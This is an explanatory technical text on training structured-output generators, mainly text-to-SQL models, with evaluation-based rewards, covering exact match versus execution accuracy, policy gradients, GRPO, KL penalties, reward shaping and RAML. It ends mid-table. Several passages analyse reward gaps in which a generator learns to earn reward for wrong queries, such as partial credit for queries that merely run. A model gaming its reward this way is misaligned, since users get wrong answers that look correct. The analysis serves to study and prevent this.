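# Training Structured-Output Generators with Rewards Based on Evaluation

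## Structured outputs, gold answers and generation as a series of decisions

A structured output is one whose parts must fit together under rules, such as a database query, a computer program, a table, an XML file or a sentence. A generator (today usually a large language model) writes it one piece at a time, but people judge the whole output, and one wrong column name can ruin an otherwise correct query. Training with rewards based on evaluation therefore uses scores for complete outputs. The generator produces the outputs, a program scores each one using the measure that will later be used to evaluate the system, or a similar one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. The usual alternative is to train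 the generator to copy one reference answer for each input.

The approach is about a decade old in neural text generation. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied it to translation, summarisation and image captioning, using the usual test scores for those tasks as the reward. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, applied it to database queries and computed the reward by running each query. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, date its large-language-model form to 2025 and write that many of the strongest systems on public leaderboards for turning questions into queries now rely on it.

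*Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) formally defines structured prediction. An output y consists of a variable number of parts y₁, y₂, …, y_T, and every possible output for an input x has a cost. The task is to find a function h that minimizes the expected cost of h(x). The cost is assigned to the whole output and need not be a sum of costs for its parts.

### Three queries and two ways to score them

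Suppose a shop keeps its sales in one table called Orders. The columns follow an example in Dave and colleagues' survey, and the rows are invented.

| order_id | customer_id | order_date | year | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2022-11-03 | 2022 | 80 |
| 2 | 23 | 2023-02-14 | 2023 | 150 |
| 3 | 17 | 2023-06-30 | 2023 | 60 |
| 4 | 31 | 2023-09-08 | 2023 | 240 |

Someone asks, "Which orders from 2023 came to more than 100 dollars?" A training dataset pairs a question like this with a gold output, the reference answer. Here the gold output is a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

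```
SELECT order_id FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023 AND amount > 100
```

A generator might write the two conditions the other way round, which changes nothing about the meaning:

```
SELECT order_id FROM Orders WHERE amount > 100 AND year = 2023
```

It might also forget the year:

```
SELECT order_id FROM Orders WHERE amount > 100
```

This last query is wrong because it selects large orders from any year. On these four rows it still returns orders 2 and 4, as the gold query does, because the only order from 2022 happens to be small.

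Exact match counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the gold output. Execution accuracy runs both queries and compares what comes back. For N test questions, with Qᵢ the gold query, Q̂ᵢ the generated one, Dᵢ the database and f(Q, D) the result of running Q on D, Dave and colleagues write the two measures as

EM = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Q̂ᵢ = Qᵢ]

EX = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(Q̂ᵢ, Dᵢ) = f(Qᵢ, Dᵢ)]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

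| Query | Orders returned | Exact match | Execution | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Conditions swapped | 2, 4 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Year missing | 2, 4 | 0 | 1 | No |

Exact match can reject a correct query, while execution can accept one that is wrong. If the shop had also sold something for 300 dollars in 2022, the query without the year would have returned that order too and failed. So the execution score depends partly on which rows the test database contains. Zhong and colleagues reported both measures in 2017 because they knew of both problems. Their example of a coincidental match was a pair of queries, one counting names and the other counting social security numbers, which give the same result as long as no two people with different names share a number.

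Published figures for "exact match" need care because the term covers several procedures. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) first standardises capitalisation, spacing, aliases and the order of the selected columns, but the query with swapped conditions would still fail to match. It would match under the rule used by Spider, a widely used collection of questions and databases. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) explains that this rule splits each query into clauses and compares their contents as sets, so order doesn't matter. The rule would still reject a correct query that filtered for 2023 using `order_date` instead of `year`. According to Dave and colleagues, one version also ignores constants. That version would accept a query for orders from 1999 above 5 dollars. Below, exact match means that the output is identical to the gold output.

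### Training on gold tokens

Standard training uses the gold output directly. The generator works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For the gold sequence w₁, …, w_T, training lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Maximum likelihood training, also called cross-entropy training, raises the probability of each gold token given the input and the gold tokens before it. Always supplying the gold prefix is called teacher forcing. This training takes little compute because the generator does not have to generate any output, and every gold token provides a training signal.

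After `WHERE`, either `year` or `amount` can lead to a correct query, and a sensible generator might give each a probability of one half. The gold query has `year` here, so the loss at this token is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and it reaches zero only when `year` has all the probability. Training therefore pushes the generator away from a correct answer. Zhong and colleagues made the same point about swapped conditions, and for that reason they trained the `WHERE` clause by reinforcement learning.

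The more general problem is that the loss depends only on the probability of the gold output. As *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) puts it, "all negative outputs are equally wrong". The loss treats the swapped query, the query without the year and a string of gibberish the same. In practice, a query that shares its opening words with the gold query will also gain some probability, but because of its similar wording, regardless of which rows it returns.

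Norouzi and colleagues tested whether this indifference does harm. They replaced the single gold target with randomly altered versions of it, sampling those with a smaller edit distance (fewer insertions, deletions and substitutions) more often, and then trained in the ordinary way. Speech recognition and translation both improved. The best results came from settings in which the generator almost never trained on the unaltered gold output, which is hard to explain if the right goal is to copy that output exactly.

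Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, showed how close standard training already is to reinforcement learning. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the generator gives to a complete output y, and y* for the gold output. The direction in which standard training moves the parameters is

∇ log π(y* | x) = E over y drawn from π of { 1[y = y*] · (1/π(y | x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) }

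The identity holds because the generator produces the gold output with probability π(y* | x), which cancels the fraction. Apart from that fraction, the right-hand side is the ordinary update for a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The fraction becomes very large when the generator assigns the gold output a low probability, and Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training to this. Cancelling the fraction, token by token, raised the average score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks to 31.6, compared with 18.0 after standard training and 15.9 with no further training. Their corrected method still rewards only the gold output, so this gain comes from the weighting. Giving credit to the swapped query takes a separate change, which is to replace "same text" with "same result" inside the brackets.

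The other fault is that the generator always continues a gold prefix during training, but in use it continues its own output, including mistakes that training never prepared it for. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias. In the shop example, standard training on this question covers only the case where the year condition comes first and the query ends after `amount > 100`. If a generator has learned to stop after `amount > 100` and writes that condition first, it will stop there and omit the year.

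An obvious repair is to feed the generator some of its own tokens during training and keep the gold tokens as targets, but Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that those targets may no longer fit what the generator has written. If the gold sentence is "I took a long walk" and the generator has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again. The damage is worse with the shop query, where the targets after `WHERE amount` continue with `= 2023 AND amount > 100`, and the generator learns to write queries for orders of exactly 2,023 dollars.

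How much harm exposure bias does in practice is in dispute. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, treated generation as imitation of an expert and borrowed a bound from that field. If a generator makes an average error of ε per step on gold prefixes, its excess error R over T steps of its own writing lies between two limits:

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies when mistakes cause no further mistakes, and the upper limit when each one makes everything after it wrong. For a query of 12 tokens and an error rate of 1 percent, the limits are 0.12 and 1.44. Arora and colleagues measured the small language model GPT-2 continuing Wikipedia text, using a fine-tuned copy as the expert, and found that error grew roughly with the square of the length. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended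 Language Generation*. They let a model continue either real text or its own text and compared the quality of the continuations. Across five measures and prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, the ratio of the two quality scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.008, with little sign of growth. The model returned to writing passable text even after prefixes whose words had been shuffled.

Both experiments used open-ended prose, which can stray and still end up acceptable. A query can't, so the results of Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues in *SEARNN* are probably more relevant here. They trained small networks on structured tasks with a loss that accounts for how bad each wrong output is, and varied whether the training prefixes came from the gold output or from the network. On a spelling-correction task with heavy corruption, standard training gave an error of 43.0, while the new loss gave 43.3 with gold prefixes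 and 37.5 with the network's own. Character recognition showed the same pattern less strongly. On a third task, dividing sentences into phrases, the network's own prefixes again did better than gold ones, but in that comparison both did worse than standard training.

Exposure bias remains a problem in larger models. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes a current remedy, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the output and a teacher model supplies a next-token target at every prefix the student reaches. This deals with exposure bias wherever a good teacher exists, but the student still learns to imitate the teacher's tokens, and training doesn't include running the finished query.

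### Generation as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning addresses both faults, because the generator trains on outputs it wrote itself and the score can distinguish between them. To apply it, researchers describe generation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice made up of states, actions, transitions and rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out the version now in general use:

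- The state is the input together with the output so far, sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).
- The action is the next token, yₜ.
- The transition appends that token, so sₜ₊₁ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ).

The policy is the generator, which assigns a probability to each possible action. All the randomness comes from the policy, since appending a given token to a given state always produces the same next state. Some generators revise a draft instead of writing from left to right. For these, the state is the input and the current draft, the action is an edit, and the transition applies the edit.

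The reward is zero until the output is complete. *Hista and Numca* (2026) writes this as R = r(sₜ₊₁) if sₜ₊₁ is a final state and R = 0 otherwise, with no discount for rewards that come late. If every word, number and symbol counts as one token, the gold query from the shop unfolds like this:

| Step | Output so far | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | `SELECT` | 0 |
| 2 | `SELECT` | `order_id` | 0 |
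| … | … | … | 0 |
| 12 | `SELECT order_id … AND amount >` | `100` | 0 |
| 13 | the complete query | end marker | 1 |

An MDP must satisfy the Markov condition, which says that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Query generation satisfies this condition even though a query's result depends on every token, including the column chosen eleven steps before the end, because the final state contains the whole output, which is all anyone needs to run the query. The condition would fail if the state held only the latest token, since nobody can score a query from the number 100. It could also fail for a generator that edits drafts, if the reward depended on the route taken (the number of edits, say) and the state recorded only the current draft. Adding an edit counter to the state would fix that example.

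A simpler view treats the full output as a single action. *CPGD* (2025) describes this "response-level" process alongside the token-by-token one. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) go further in *RL in Name Only?* and argue that the token-level process, as people commonly set it up, reduces to a contextual bandit. This is a one-decision problem in which the system receives a context, picks one option and gets a reward. Here the context is the question, the options are all possible complete queries, and writing tokens is just how the generator builds the query it picks.

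Their description fits the shop example well, because only the tokens the generator writes change the state. The argument is somewhat weaker when a generator can run trial queries and read the results before it answers, because the state then also includes the database's output.

Scoring whole outputs therefore does not depend on the step-by-step view. A bandit can have any reward at all. What the steps provide is a way to act on the score. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ sequences of only ten words, and no generator can keep a separate probability for each. It computes the probability of an output as a product over its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

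log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

One number for the finished query can thus become an adjustment at each token, which is the business of policy-gradient methods such as GRPO.

The formal precedent for this approach appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2009 under the name structured-prediction MDP. Its central result is that finding an optimal policy for the process is equivalent to minimising the empirical loss, meaning the average loss on the training examples. If the only reward comes at the end and equals minus the loss of the finished output, the average total reward over the training set is minus the empirical loss, so a policy that maximises this reward also minimises the loss. The construction does not assume that the loss splits into parts, and it does not need an expert who can say what the best next step would be after a mistake. In experiments it handled a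 tree-transformation task on which most earlier models had failed.

The equivalence doesn't show how hard the optimal policy is to find or how well it will do on new questions. The policy is also optimal only with respect to the given loss. If the loss is 0 whenever a query returns the gold rows, the query without the year has a loss of 0, so a policy that always writes it is optimal for that example.

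### Reward, evaluation measure and purpose

The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. The evaluation measure is the score people use to judge outputs after training, such as execution accuracy for queries or BLEU, which measures word overlap, for translations. The purpose is what users want from the system. In the shop example, they want a list of the large orders from 2023, both today and after next month's sales are added. A reward gap is a difference between which outputs earn a high reward and which ones score well on the evaluation measure or serve the purpose.

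The reward and the evaluation measure are both explicit procedures, so the gap between them can be inspected. If a developer trains with exact match as the reward and tests with execution accuracy, for example, the query with swapped conditions gets a reward of 0 but a test score of 1. Developers sometimes make the two differ on purpose. Norouzi and colleagues noted that rewards are often so sparse that a generator has trouble finding any good output to learn from. One response is to give partial credit, which is a reward for an output that is correct in some respects.

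It is harder to check an output against its purpose, because nobody has written the purpose down in full. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) calls execution accuracy a flawed proxy and describes errors in both directions. Wrong queries pass when the test data are thin, most easily when both the wrong query and the gold one return nothing. Useful queries fail over details that the user does not care about. If the shop's generator sorted its answer by amount, largest first, it would return order 4 before order 2, and a strict comparison would mark the answer wrong. *ESQ-Bench* avoids this error by ignoring row order unless the question specifies an order. Once a system is in use, there is usually nothing to compare its output with, because real users' questions arrive without gold queries, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) observes.

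An evaluation-aligned reward copies or closely follows the evaluation measure. This closes the gap between reward and measure but leaves the gap between the measure and its purpose unchanged. For example, a policy might write the gold query with probability 0.2, the swapped query with probability 0.2 and the query without the year with probability 0.6. If the reward is based on execution on the four rows above, this policy's expected reward is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1, the maximum. A policy that divides its probability evenly between the two correct queries also receives 1, so the reward on this example does not favor it. The 0.6 is false positive reward, which is reward for a wrong output. If the table included the 300-dollar order from 2022, the first policy would receive 0.4 and the second would still receive 1.

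## How one score for a finished output changes every step that produced it

When the shop's table includes the 300-dollar order from 2022, the policy that leaves out the year 60 percent of the time has an expected reward of 0.4. Training should raise this expected reward by adjusting the generator's parameters, the numbers that determine its token probabilities. But the reward comes from running a query on a database, and no formula links the returned rows to the parameters.

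### From expected reward to a gradient

Write θ for the parameters, π_θ for the policy they produce and r(y) for the reward of an output y. The quantity to raise is the expected reward

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(y)

and its gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on θ, because a given query returns the same rows whatever the parameters are. So

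∇J = Σ_y r(y) ∇π_θ(y | x)

This sum runs over every possible query, which is far too many to compute. The chain rule gives ∇log π = ∇π / π, or ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over outputs that the generator itself produces:

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E over y drawn from π_θ of { r(y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) }

A trainer can estimate an average from a few sampled outputs. The reward is now only a multiplier and isn't differentiated, so it can come from a database, a compiler or a person.

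The remaining step is to divide the gradient among the tokens. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does this for a general decision process, where the probability of a whole episode τ also depends on which question comes up and on how the environment responds:

log p_θ(τ) = log d(s₁) + Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, yₜ)

Here d is the probability of the starting state and P the probability of each transition. Neither contains θ, so both have a gradient of zero and drop out. In plain text generation the transitions are certain anyway, but the terms also vanish when the environment is a database whose replies nobody could predict. What is left is

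∇J = E { r(y) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) }

The one score multiplies a term for every token.

A toy policy with one adjustable number for each of the three queries illustrates the effect. Exponentiating and normalising those numbers gives the probabilities, and the gradient for each number is π(y)(r(y) − J). That is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the gold query, the same for the swapped one, and 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 for the query without the year. On the original four rows, where all three queries earned 1, every gradient is zero, so training doesn't change the wrong query's probability.

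Williams (1992) published this family of methods under the name REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, both for single decisions and for episodes with one reward at the end. This doesn't guarantee that training finds the best solution. Williams pointed out that one simple two-action version can settle permanently on the worse action, even though its average movement always favours the better one. He also found in early trials that the obvious reward functions tended to have bad local maxima, and that success often depended on choosing the reward carefully.

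### Noise, baselines and drift

A gradient estimate from a few samples can be correct on average but too noisy to be of much use. Suppose a policy picks one of two queries with equal probability, and a scorer gives 11 to the right query and 10 to the wrong one. Because both scores are positive, each update makes the sampled query more likely, even if it is the wrong one. For the right query's logit, a single sample gives an estimated gradient of either 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 or 10 × (−0.5) = −5. These average to the correct value, 0.25, but it takes a great many samples to estimate it reliably.

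Subtracting a baseline b from the reward removes most of this noise. With b = 10.5, the two possible estimates become 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5), so every sample gives exactly 0.25. The subtraction leaves the average alone because

E { b ∇log π_θ(y | x) } = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

as long as b does not depend on the output sampled. The difference r(y) − b is an estimate of the advantage.

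A baseline can't help when no sampled output earns a reward. If one sampled query in a thousand is right, a batch of eight contains a right one less than 1 percent of the time, and every query in the other batches scores zero. According to Norouzi and colleagues, every earlier attempt to train structured-output generators directly on expected reward started with a generator already trained on gold outputs. One reason is that the reward is sparse.

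Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual choice for language models, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished output. This network is typically about as large as the generator. PPO also makes several updates from one batch of samples. To stop these from going too far, it computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the generator wrote it. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the updates.

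A further restraint applies over the whole run. Trainers often subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for drifting from the starting model π_ref. The divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the generator's own outputs. If the penalty applies to whole outputs, the best policy has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(y)/β)

When training starts from the shop's policy and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, a heavy penalty of β = 1 leads to probabilities of about 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36, so the wrong query remains the most likely. At β = 0.04 it practically disappears. On the original four rows, where all three queries earn 1, the exponentials cancel and the best policy is the starting one, with the wrong query still at 0.6. The penalty can keep a generator from finding new ways to earn undeserved reward, but it also preserves the ones the generator started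 with. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common where a program checks the answers, and that many trainers now switch it off.

### Four queries under GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's limit on updates and discards the second network. For each question the generator writes a group of G outputs, and the group supplies its own baseline:

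Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH set. Training used 64 outputs per question, a learned model as the scorer, and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

Suppose the generator writes four queries for the shop. The first returns the right orders and earns 1. The second leaves out the amount and returns orders 2, 3 and 4, but it earns 0.1 because it runs. The other two fail because they name columns that don't exist, so they earn 0. The mean is 0.275. The standard deviation is about 0.42 if we divide by four inside the square root, as Bay and Yearick (2026) do in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The first query's advantage is 0.725 / 0.42, or about 1.72. The table compares this group with two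 others.

| Rewards | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.72, −0.42, −0.65, −0.65 | 0.725, −0.175, −0.275, −0.275 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.075, −0.025, −0.025, −0.025 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |

The last two groups have identical GRPO advantages. Multiplying every reward in a group by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so the factor cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When no query is right, the consolation reward of 0.1 therefore pushes the generator towards a wrong query as strongly as a reward of 1 would push it towards a right one. In the first group, the same wrong query also earns 0.1 but has a negative advantage. Setting the consolation reward to 0.1 thus keeps its effect small only in groups that also contain a right query.

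This will happen most on hard questions, where correct queries are rare. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) analyses rewards that give some credit for a well-formed wrong answer, and offers a related warning that the model tends to optimise for the format when the format is easy and the problem is hard.

Developers still have a good reason to give partial credit. If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. When rewards are 0 or 1, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G for a group of G outputs to a question with success rate p. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to measured success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems and found that in 44 percent of groups of eight, all the outputs would earn the same reward. Partial credit can give the outputs in all-wrong groups different rewards,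 which lets those groups contribute.

Dr. GRPO, a variant, drops the division by the standard deviation (the table's last column). The consolation reward then has a tenth of the force of full marks again, though it still pushes the model towards the wrong query. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends the change because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions that are almost decided. A lone right output among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each right output in an even split. That comparison overstates the effect because the lopsided group has only one right output. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick proved that GRPO's whole update for a question is the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong outputs, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G outputs are right. The multiplier is 0.33 for one right output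 in eight and 0.5 for four. Without the division, the figures are 0.11 and 0.25. The even split has the larger multiplier in both cases, and the division only reduces the ratio between the two. Lambert adds that this reduction may be useful, since a hard question with a single right output can be exactly the kind the model should learn from.

Strictly, the group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the output it applies to, because the mean includes that output's own reward, but this does little harm. Averaging only the other three rewards would give the first query an advantage of 1 − 0.033 = 0.967, and the group mean gives three quarters of that, 0.725. The same factor applies to every output in the group, so changing the step size compensates for it. Another bias is harder to correct, and it arises because only mixed groups, those with both right and wrong outputs, contribute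 to training. A mixed group of eight has a mean of at least 0.125 even if the generator succeeds only once in a hundred tries, so the advantage of a right output is too small. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

### Which token deserves the credit

GRPO assigns an output's advantage to all of its tokens. If the generator writes `SELECT order_id FROM Orders WHERE amount > 100` and stops, its only mistake is stopping there, but training lowers the probability of all eight tokens before the end marker as well as the marker itself. Williams had already reported that REINFORCE with one reward per episode was especially slow, and attributed this to "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

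The method still works because outputs overlap. If that query is in a group of two with the swapped query, which begins with the same eight tokens and continues with `AND year = 2023`, their advantages are −1 and +1, respectively. The updates cancel on the shared tokens, and at the ninth position training makes `AND` more likely and the end marker less likely, as it should. Penalties on harmless tokens average out in this way, but only over many samples.

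In GRPO's original form, the cancellation isn't exact because the objective also divides each output's contribution by its length. The right query has 13 tokens, counting the end marker, and the wrong one has 9, so each shared token gets 1/13 − 1/9, a small push towards lower probability. The same division weakens the penalty on long failures. An advantage of −0.65 is −0.05 per token over 13 tokens but only −0.005 over 130. *What Broke & Why* notes that this favours longer wrong answers. Dr. GRPO corrects this as well.

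Assigning credit more finely requires more information than one final score. PPO's second network supplies a separate estimate at each token. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring every reasoning step, with each token's advantage being the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. *SERL-SQL* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses results from the database instead. After the generator writes a trial query, a copy of it receives the query's result and recalculates the probability of each token. Tokens that become more probable get a larger share of the advantage in a successful attempt, and tokens that become less probable get more of the blame in a failed one. The weights have upper and lower bounds and apply only to queries and other actions, and the task reward alone determines whether a token is reinforced or discouraged. Without this hindsight step, accuracy on BIRD,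 a benchmark of questions about realistic databases, fell from 74.95 to 71.94 percent. Removing the step that first selects the relevant tables and columns lowered accuracy by more, 8.5 points, so on this evidence credit assignment matters but is not the main constraint.

When a generator queries a database before answering, its transcript contains text it didn't write. For example, it might run `SELECT DISTINCT year FROM Orders` and get back 2022 and 2023. In the derivation, those two numbers belong to the transition term, which drops out. An implementation that adds up the log-probabilities of every token in the transcript would put them back in and train the generator to predict what the database returns. *ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving the returned tokens out of the loss, which is called masking. Those tokens stay in the generator's context, so they still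 affect the probability of every token it writes afterwards.

### When extra reward leaves the best policy alone

Another way to guide the early steps is to pay for progress along the way. The danger is that the generator learns to collect the payments. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of payment that avoids it. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′

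F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards, equal to 1 here. The policies that were optimal before remain optimal, whatever Φ is. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also establishes a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the decision process.

The proof for finite episodes is that, with γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel and the shaping rewards add up to Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the required condition that the potential of every final state must be zero. The total is then −Φ(first state), which the generator's choices cannot change. For example, if Φ is 0.5 for any unfinished query that contains `year = 2023` and 0 otherwise, the gold query gains 0.5 when it completes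 that condition and loses 0.5 at the end marker, so its total reward is still 1.

Nothing later cancels partial credit on a finished output, so it amounts to giving final states a potential above zero, and the amount differs from one output to the next. Shaping rewards that obey the theorem add the same total to every output for a question, so if a trainer sums them into one score per output, GRPO removes them when it subtracts the group mean. Any partial credit that changes GRPO's advantages must therefore lie outside the theorem. Giving the rewards step by step avoids this cancellation, but *TACO* (2026), which uses potentials to train models that call tools, warns that the guarantee does not fully carry over once GRPO has normalised the signal.

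A reward can be harmless even if the theorem doesn't cover it. Under the scheme that gives 1, 0.1 and 0, a right query still scores highest, so a policy that always writes one is still optimal. Other schemes do change which policy is best. *Length Value Model* (2026) contrasts potential-based shaping with a direct penalty on length, which changes the objective. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, the 13-token gold query would score 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, which is worse than the −0.1 a generator would get for ending its output immediately.

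Partial credit can also rank a wrong query above a correct one. Suppose a scorer gives 1 for a correct result and adds 0.6 for each of the gold query's two conditions that appears word for word. A wrong query that copies both conditions but returns customer numbers gets 1.2. A correct query that filters on `order_date` and writes `100 < amount` matches neither condition and gets 1. The gold query still scores highest, at 2.2, but that does little to help a generator that has only written the other two.

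Even the mild scheme can reward a generator more for a wrong answer than for its best attempt at a hard question. If that attempt has a 5 percent chance of being right and otherwise fails to run, it earns 0.05 on average, less than the 0.1 earned by a simple query that is certain to run but give the wrong answer.

### Using the score without sampling from the generator

All the methods so far depend on the generator to produce outputs worth rewarding. Norouzi and colleagues' training on altered gold outputs, which they call reward augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), does not. It draws the altered outputs from a fixed distribution around the gold output y*:

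q(y | y*) = exp(r(y, y*)/τ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the temperature τ sets how widely the distribution spreads. If the shop's three queries were the only candidates, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, then at τ = 0.5 the gold and swapped queries would each make up about 47 percent of the examples and the query without the year about 6 percent. The reward therefore determines which queries the generator learns to imitate, and the generator doesn't have to find them itself.

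Norouzi and colleagues showed that RAML is closely related to reinforcement learning. Maximising expected reward plus τ times the policy's entropy, which rewards randomness, is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from π_θ to q. RAML minimises the divergence from q to π_θ. Both divergences are zero when the distributions are equal, but a generator that cannot match q exactly will learn different distributions under the two objectives. RAML heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an output that is likely under q, whereas with the reinforcement-learning objective the generator can concentrate on one good output and neglect the rest. At the best temperatures, RAML cut the error rate in recognising speech sounds from 22.18 to 19.89 percent and raised the average BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 36.50 to 36.91.

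RAML requires sampling from q. Norouzi and colleagues could do this because their reward was edit distance or a simpler relative, which let them estimate how many outputs lie at each distance. Such a reward would be a poor choice for queries. The query without the year is four deletions away from the gold query, while the swapped query is six substitutions away. At τ = 0.9, the best setting for speech, the query without the year, which is wrong, would be sampled about nine times as often as the swapped query, which is right. A reward based on execution would rank them properly, but the trainer would then have to generate candidate queries and run them. RAML also leaves part of the exposure bias, since the altered outputs contain random errors rather than the ones the generator tends to make.

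In *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) replaced edit distance with rewards closer to each task's evaluation measure. They compared RAML with ordinary likelihood training on three tasks. Entity recognition, which finds names in text, is scored by F1, which balances missed names against false ones. Dependency parsing, which works out which word depends on which, is scored by the percentage of words attached to the correct word. German-to-English translation is scored by BLEU.

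| Task | Task measure: likelihood | Task measure: RAML | Exact match: likelihood | Exact match: RAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 84.9 | 86.0 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Dependency parsing | 90.7 | 91.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| Translation | 27.66 | 28.77 | 3.79 | 3.35 |

RAML did better on the task measure every time. Likelihood training did better on exact match in parsing and translation, by half a point or less, but not in entity recognition. The paper's introduction states the pattern without mentioning this exception.

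Ma and colleagues' theory explains this trade-off. Likelihood training fits the model to the true distribution of gold outputs, and picking the most probable output from that distribution is the best way to score exact matches. RAML approximates the choice with the highest expected reward, which can be a different output. Suppose translators would render a sentence as A 40 percent of the time and as B or C 30 percent each. B and C are similar enough that each scores 0.8 when the other is the reference, while A resembles neither and scores 0 against both. Choosing A gives the most exact matches, but B has the higher average reward, at 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54 compared with 0.4 for A.

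The entity-recognition runs also showed a gap between the training reward and the evaluation metric. Ma and colleagues trained on the share of words labelled correctly, because they could compute the RAML objective exactly for that reward, but evaluated with F1. When they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.3, word accuracy fell from 97.3 to 97.1 percent, still above the 97.0 percent of likelihood training. F1 fell from 86.0 to 84.7, below likelihood training's 84.9.

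## Machine translation: word overlap and learned quality scores as rewards

Unlike a database query, a translation cannot be run to check whether it is correct. A program must instead score it by comparing its words with those of a reference translation (the gold output) or by using a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Researchers have used both kinds of score as rewards.

### Counting shared words

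BLEU, the best-known word-overlap score, dates from 2002. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, noted that human evaluation could take months and offered an "automated understudy" for the times when developers need quick or frequent scores. BLEU looks at runs of one to four words. Let pₙ be the share of the n-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference, counting no run more often than the reference contains it. Then

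BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

B is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, B equals exp(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed because the minister was ill". The table scores four outputs, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

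| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They put off the meeting because the minister was sick | 6/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 31 |
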